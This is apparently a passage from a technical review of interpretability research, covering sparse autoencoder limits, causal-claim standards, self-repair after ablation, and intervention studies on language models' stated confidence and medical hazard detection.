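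Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty is partly responsible. Suppose a hidden state contains a cue, such as the word "wait", of size 1 along one direction. It also contains variation between different ways of reasoning, of total size about 1, spread over 100 directions, so each of those directions has a typical value of only 0.1. If the SAE's features match these directions exactly, the penalty reduces every activation by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than λ/2 to zero. With λ/2 = 0.3, the cue keeps an activation of 0.7, but each of the other directions exceeds the threshold only about 0.3% of the time, so the SAE loses nearly all the variation in reasoning. This is a simplified model, and Ma and colleagues note that reasoning may be spread across many features in real SAEs.

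Their results are good evidence that the name "reasoning feature" is wrong for the features they tested, but the model might still use these features when it reasons. For example, a feature that responds to "wait" might well help a model go back and check its work. When Ma and colleagues amplified three features, accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal or harmful, but the largest drop is not minimal. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is also well below the 25% expected by chance, and the intervention may have damaged the model's ability to give an answer at all.

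### Do SAEs do better than simpler methods?

If SAE features matched the model's own concepts, they should make good probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAE-based probes did not consistently improve on ordinary ones. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their benchmark's tasks. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, SAE directions generally did no better than neurons.

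Most of these tasks provide labels, which gives methods that learn from labels an advantage in finding the property the labels describe. SAEs are meant to find properties that nobody has labelled, so it seems fairer to compare them with other ways of dividing up a hidden state without labels. SAEs do better in those comparisons. Karvonen and colleagues found that the best single SAE feature for a concept predicted it much more accurately than the best single entry of the hidden state. When Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable features were from 0 to 100, random SAE features averaged 52.8 and random neurons averaged 32.6.

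A feature can be easy to interpret without being relevant to the task, so SHIFT is better evidence that SAEs are useful. But a simpler method also did fairly well. It classified biographies only by their similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and reached 83.3% accuracy without balanced labels, compared with 88.5% for SHIFT before retraining. This required the researchers to know in advance which words were relevant to the two professions. With SHIFT, a person can judge whether features are relevant after seeing them, which is easier than listing them beforehand.

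SAEs therefore seem most useful for suggesting properties to test. If a feature that affects which verb a model produces appears to respond to formal writing, researchers can label sentences by formality, train an ordinary probe, and check whether switching formality changes the verb. The probe can use the whole hidden state, including the SAE's error term.

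## How far can a finding about feature use be generalised?

Suppose a researcher edits a model's hidden state to switch formality, and the verb changes in most of a few hundred sentences. This result comes from one model, one editing method and one set of sentences. Researchers usually want to draw broader conclusions, such as that the model uses formality to choose verbs, or that formality caused a particular mistake.

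Joshi and colleagues distinguish three claims of increasing strength, which they take from Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". For the nearby noun's number, *n*, the claims are:

- Association: *n* correlates with the verb the model chooses.
- Intervention: changing *n* in the hidden state changes the model's verbs on the tested prompts.
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, the model would have chosen a different verb if *n* had been different.

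Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. If the two nouns match in nine sentences out of ten, *n* matches model A's verb 90% of the time, although changing *n* never affects A. If singular and plural are equally common, model B chooses "lock" half the time, and setting *n* to plural in every sentence makes B always choose it. But this intervention does not change B's answer to "The boy with the keys", where *n* is already plural.

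Joshi and colleagues argue that a successful intervention is not enough to support a counterfactual claim, because one also has to know what would have stayed the same. This is a serious problem in medicine, where nobody can rerun a patient's year without the drug. It is less serious for a neural network, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt on the same weights, change a single vector, and see exactly what the model would have done with that vector. Generalising from the vector to the property it encodes is harder, because many different vectors might count as encoding a singular noun, and they could lead to different verbs.

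### What can an experiment tell apart?

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state their estimand, the exact quantity they are trying to measure. Suppose we reverse *n* in every sentence given to model B. Every verb changes, but B still outputs "lock" half the time, because as many verbs switch from "lock" to "locks" as the other way round. The effect is zero if the estimand is the change in how often B outputs "lock", but 100% if it is the share of sentences whose verb changes.

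The intervention class is the set of changes the researcher can make, and an equivalence class is a set of explanations that the available evidence does not distinguish. Suppose the researcher can only copy whole hidden states between sentences whose nouns match in number. Models A and B then both produce the source sentence's verb every time, so they are in the same equivalence class unless the researcher can also change *n* alone.

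Even that intervention leaves some questions open. A model D with the margin 1.5*n* ignores the subject, but it chooses the same verb as B for every combination of *s* and *n*. An experimenter who records only verbs therefore cannot distinguish the two models. The experimenter can still conclude that the verb depends on *n*, because this is true of both models. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, that fact is identifiable from the data. Whether the subject affects the margin is not identifiable, since it does in B but not in D, but the experimenter could find out by measuring the margin.

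Published claims are often less careful than this. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had language models classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, with some human checking. About 54% of the claims used wording that a reader could take as a stronger causal claim than the method supported. Some of these were flagged only because of how the field uses certain words. For instance, the study counts "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can decode something. Without these claims, the figure falls to 47%.

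### Two copies of the same feature

Suppose a model's hidden state contains two copies of the subject's number, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and its margin is 2 × sign(*s*₁ + *s*₂). The sign is +1 for a positive sum, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The table shows what different interventions do to "The boy with the key".

| Intervention | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | Margin | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 | locks |
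| Remove *s*₁ | 0 | −1 | −2 | locks |
| Remove *s*₂ | −1 | 0 | −2 | locks |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | a guess |
| Switch *s*₁ | +1 | −1 | 0 | a guess |
| Switch *s*₁ at strength 4 | +4 | −1 | +2 | lock |
| Switch *s*₂ at strength 4 | −1 | +4 | +2 | lock |

Someone who removed only one copy would see no effect and might conclude that the model does not use that copy, even though removing both stops the model from answering correctly. A researcher who pushed *s*₁ hard could claim that *s*₁ is the model's number feature, and another could claim the same about *s*₂ with equally good evidence.

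Testing the copies together solves the problem here, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many candidates, since twenty features have over a million combinations. INLP would remove both copies without such a search, though it might also remove correlated information.

Rival explanations can also involve different algorithms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is true.

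Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the XOR network using interchange interventions. Both algorithms got perfect scores, each at several places in the network. The researchers also found many parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest, and several consistent interpretations of the same part. The ambiguity therefore arises even without the unlimited nonlinear maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. However, XOR has only four possible inputs, so few swaps could rule out an explanation. A language task provides far more tests but also has far more candidate explanations.

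How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that one could accept any explanation that allows prediction or control. In the model with two copies, knowing about *s*₁ is enough to change the verb, but not to prevent the model from using the subject's number.

### Self-repair

In the toy model, the second copy does the same thing whether or not the first is there, but in a real language model, other components can change what they do after an intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so models can develop backups without that obvious cause.

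Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads. A head can directly raise the score of the correct next word through what it adds to the final hidden state. If a head contributes 0.5 this way and nothing else changes, ablating it should lower the score by about 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

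One experiment replaced each attention head's output with that head's output on unrelated text. In Pythia-1B, over a million tokens, the rest of the model partly compensated for the loss of many heads, an effect called self-repair. The same was true in other model families and sizes. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model overcompensated, so the correct word's score went up.

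Part of the repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before producing its scores, the model divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. Ablating a head tends to make the state smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S is the original size and S′ the size after ablation,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling by 2% offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of self-repair. Some of the rest comes from neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components write, and do so less when there is less to cancel.

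These studies ablated heads and layers rather than the features for a particular property, so they do not show how often models restore an ablated feature. It can happen, though: BERT's later layers recovered part-of-speech information that Elazar and colleagues had erased from earlier layers. Barez and colleagues also warn that a concept can survive the ablation of an SAE feature because other features express it too. A negative result is therefore more convincing if probes on later layers show that the property has not returned.

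### How does a model arrive at its stated confidence?

Combining interventions can rule out some of these alternatives. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The model chose from ten labels ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

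They wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence only when it has to state it, or already when it has finished reading the answer. In the prompt, a line break separates the answer from the request for a rating. Gemma can attend only to earlier tokens, so at the line break it has not yet seen the request. If the hidden state there affects the rating, the model must have started its evaluation before anyone asked for one. (The prompt does begin by announcing a question and an earlier answer, which might hint at what is coming.)

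They ran four kinds of intervention:

- For steering, they took the difference between the average states of the 25 most confident and 25 least confident trials. Adding this direction at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21–25 of 62. At the final colon, just before the rating, it was strongest in layers 30–35.
- For patching, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which reduced confidence to the lowest label. Restoring the original state at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence.
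- For noising, they replaced the state at the line break with an average over 50 confident and 50 unconfident trials. This partly disrupted the ratings.
- They also swapped line-break states between trials. The rating moved towards the donor's confidence, by more than swaps between equally confident trials could explain.

None of these interventions had a comparable effect at the next token. Together, these results are good evidence that the state at the line break influences the rating. The swaps are especially useful because the control also inserts a state from another question, so general disruption cannot explain the difference.

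What the state represents is less clear. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that it is a richer evaluation of the answer than the probabilities the model gave to the answer's words. Six summaries of those probabilities predicted 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the state at the line break predicted a further 38%. But this is an association, and probes could also decode confidence from the next token, where steering had no effect. The steering direction and the swapped states may mix several kinds of information, so the interventions do not show which kind changed the rating. The researchers also cite the finding that intervening just before the answer, where the model computes the probability of its first word, had no effect on confidence. However, the model could pick up information about that probability later, when it processes the answer.

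Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the edited states stayed within natural variation. At the line break in layer 25, 95% of pairs of states from different trials had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. The patched, noised and weakly steered states were within this range, with a similarity of 0.999 to the originals. The more strongly steered states were outside it, at 0.992 and 0.994, although the researchers write that all the edits stayed inside. Strong steering turned the state by six or seven degrees, while 95% of natural pairs are less than four degrees apart.

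This does not undermine the main result, since weak steering also worked and equally large edits at the next token had no effect. But even edits that stay close to natural states could act through a hidden pathway.

The study also contains two examples of redundancy. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons step by step before answering, patching and swapping at the line break had an effect, but noising had none. Probes could also read the model's confidence from the end of its written reasoning, so the model probably had another source for this information. In Gemma, preventing the final colon from attending to the line break had no effect with the original prompt, which has over a hundred tokens between the two. With a much shorter prompt, it changed about 21% of the ratings. In the longer prompt, the information apparently had other routes to the colon.

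### When a probe does better than the model

If we know where a model encodes the right answer, we might hope to correct its mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this with 400 descriptions of medical cases, 144 of which involved a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards (45%), but a linear probe on its hidden states distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

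The study compared four approaches. One used Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can adjust. The other three used Qwen. One of these changed 20 SAE features associated with hazards, and the other two steered along the difference between detected and missed hazards, one in layer 22 and one in layer 23, where the probe did best. Layer 22 was chosen by tracking how the model ranked words such as "emergency" from layer to layer. The table shows the best result for each approach, along with random controls.

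| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering in layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering in layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction at half that strength | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

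In Steerling, changing the hazard concepts was no better than changing random ones. Its best result came from switching the hazard concepts off, which suggests that the intervention was just disturbing the model. Steering in layer 23 did help, but it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The table leaves out the harmless cases, so it does not show whether steering caused false alarms.

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what Qwen "knows" and what it does. This gap compares two different measures, since the AUROC scores how well the probe ranks cases, while 45% is the share of hazards that the model reported. That share also depends on how the researchers scored Qwen's free-text answers. They searched the answers for keywords, and a refined version of this scoring raised the share from 45% to 73%.

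The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that used only the source of each case would get an AUROC of about 0.83. This is well short of 0.982, but the source could account for a good part of the probe's success.

Qwen may still use the information about hazards, even though the corrections failed. None of the interventions moved the state along the probe's own direction, and the steering direction in layer 23 had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction from harmless to hazardous cases. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change to the SAE features, but they did not test this. The edit may instead have been too weak. They trained the SAE on only 62,662 tokens, and about 1,455 of its features were active at a time, so the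 20 edited features were a small part of the state.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found a similar gap between what probes recover and what models answer, and showed how much the conclusion can depend on the intervention. They asked eight language models about cause and effect in imaginary worlds, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. Linear probes recovered the answer that followed from the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' answers were right only 35–53% of the time.

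They then took a direction for the answer and intervened on it in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B:

- Erasing the direction removed 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for ordinary questions and for versions with cause and effect reversed. Erasing a random direction had no such effect.
- Pushing the state along the same direction changed accuracy on the imaginary-world questions by at most 2.5 percentage points.
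- Copying the whole hidden state from a matched commonsense question corrected 57% of the 42 wrong answers.

The direction may matter even if it cannot change the answer alone, just as switching the subject's number in model B changes the margin but never the verb. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their push may also have been too small, or their sample too small to detect its effect. The result from copying the whole state is less informative than it looks because Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, so a state this close to the output may contain little more than the other question's answer.

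### New prompts and new models

Joshi and colleagues use the term transportability for the question of when a causal effect found in one setting will hold in another. In the simplest case, the effect on each kind of prompt stays the same and only the mix of prompts changes. The average effect in the new setting is then

new effect = Σ (share of each kind in the new setting) × (effect on that kind)

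Hao and Linzen's experiment shows why it helps to report the effects separately for each kind of sentence. Their edit at the subject's position in BERT's early layers reversed nearly all verbs after "The author that the teachers admire", but none after "The author that admires the teachers". If a tenth of the sentences in a new collection were of the first kind and the rest were of the second, we should expect the edit to reverse about a tenth of the verbs. We could not have predicted this from the average over the original sentences. This calculation does not work if the new collection contains untested kinds of sentence, or if the model processes familiar kinds differently there.

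Kumaran and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a finding can generalise. They repeated their interventions with ratings from 0 to 100, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and with Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral. Each time, the line break mattered and the next token did not, except that noising failed in Magistral. Steering had a weaker effect in Qwen, and with multiple-choice questions and in Magistral, swaps raised low confidence more than they lowered high confidence.

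The repeated experiments suggest that several models store information about confidence in the same place, but they don't show that a direction learned from trivia questions would control confidence on mathematics problems. Kumaran and colleagues also did not reword the prompts within each format, and model edits and steering vectors from other studies have failed after such changes.

A direction found in one model cannot simply be added to another whose hidden states have a different number of dimensions. Researchers usually have to find a new direction, and the same procedure can work much less well in the second model. Sakata and colleagues found this when they moved from Llama to a larger Qwen model. Barez and colleagues note that most evidence about SAEs comes from the Llama and Gemma families, so it is uncertain how far that evidence applies to other models.

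Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same model and data from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of its features reappear. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare or context-specific ones vary much more.
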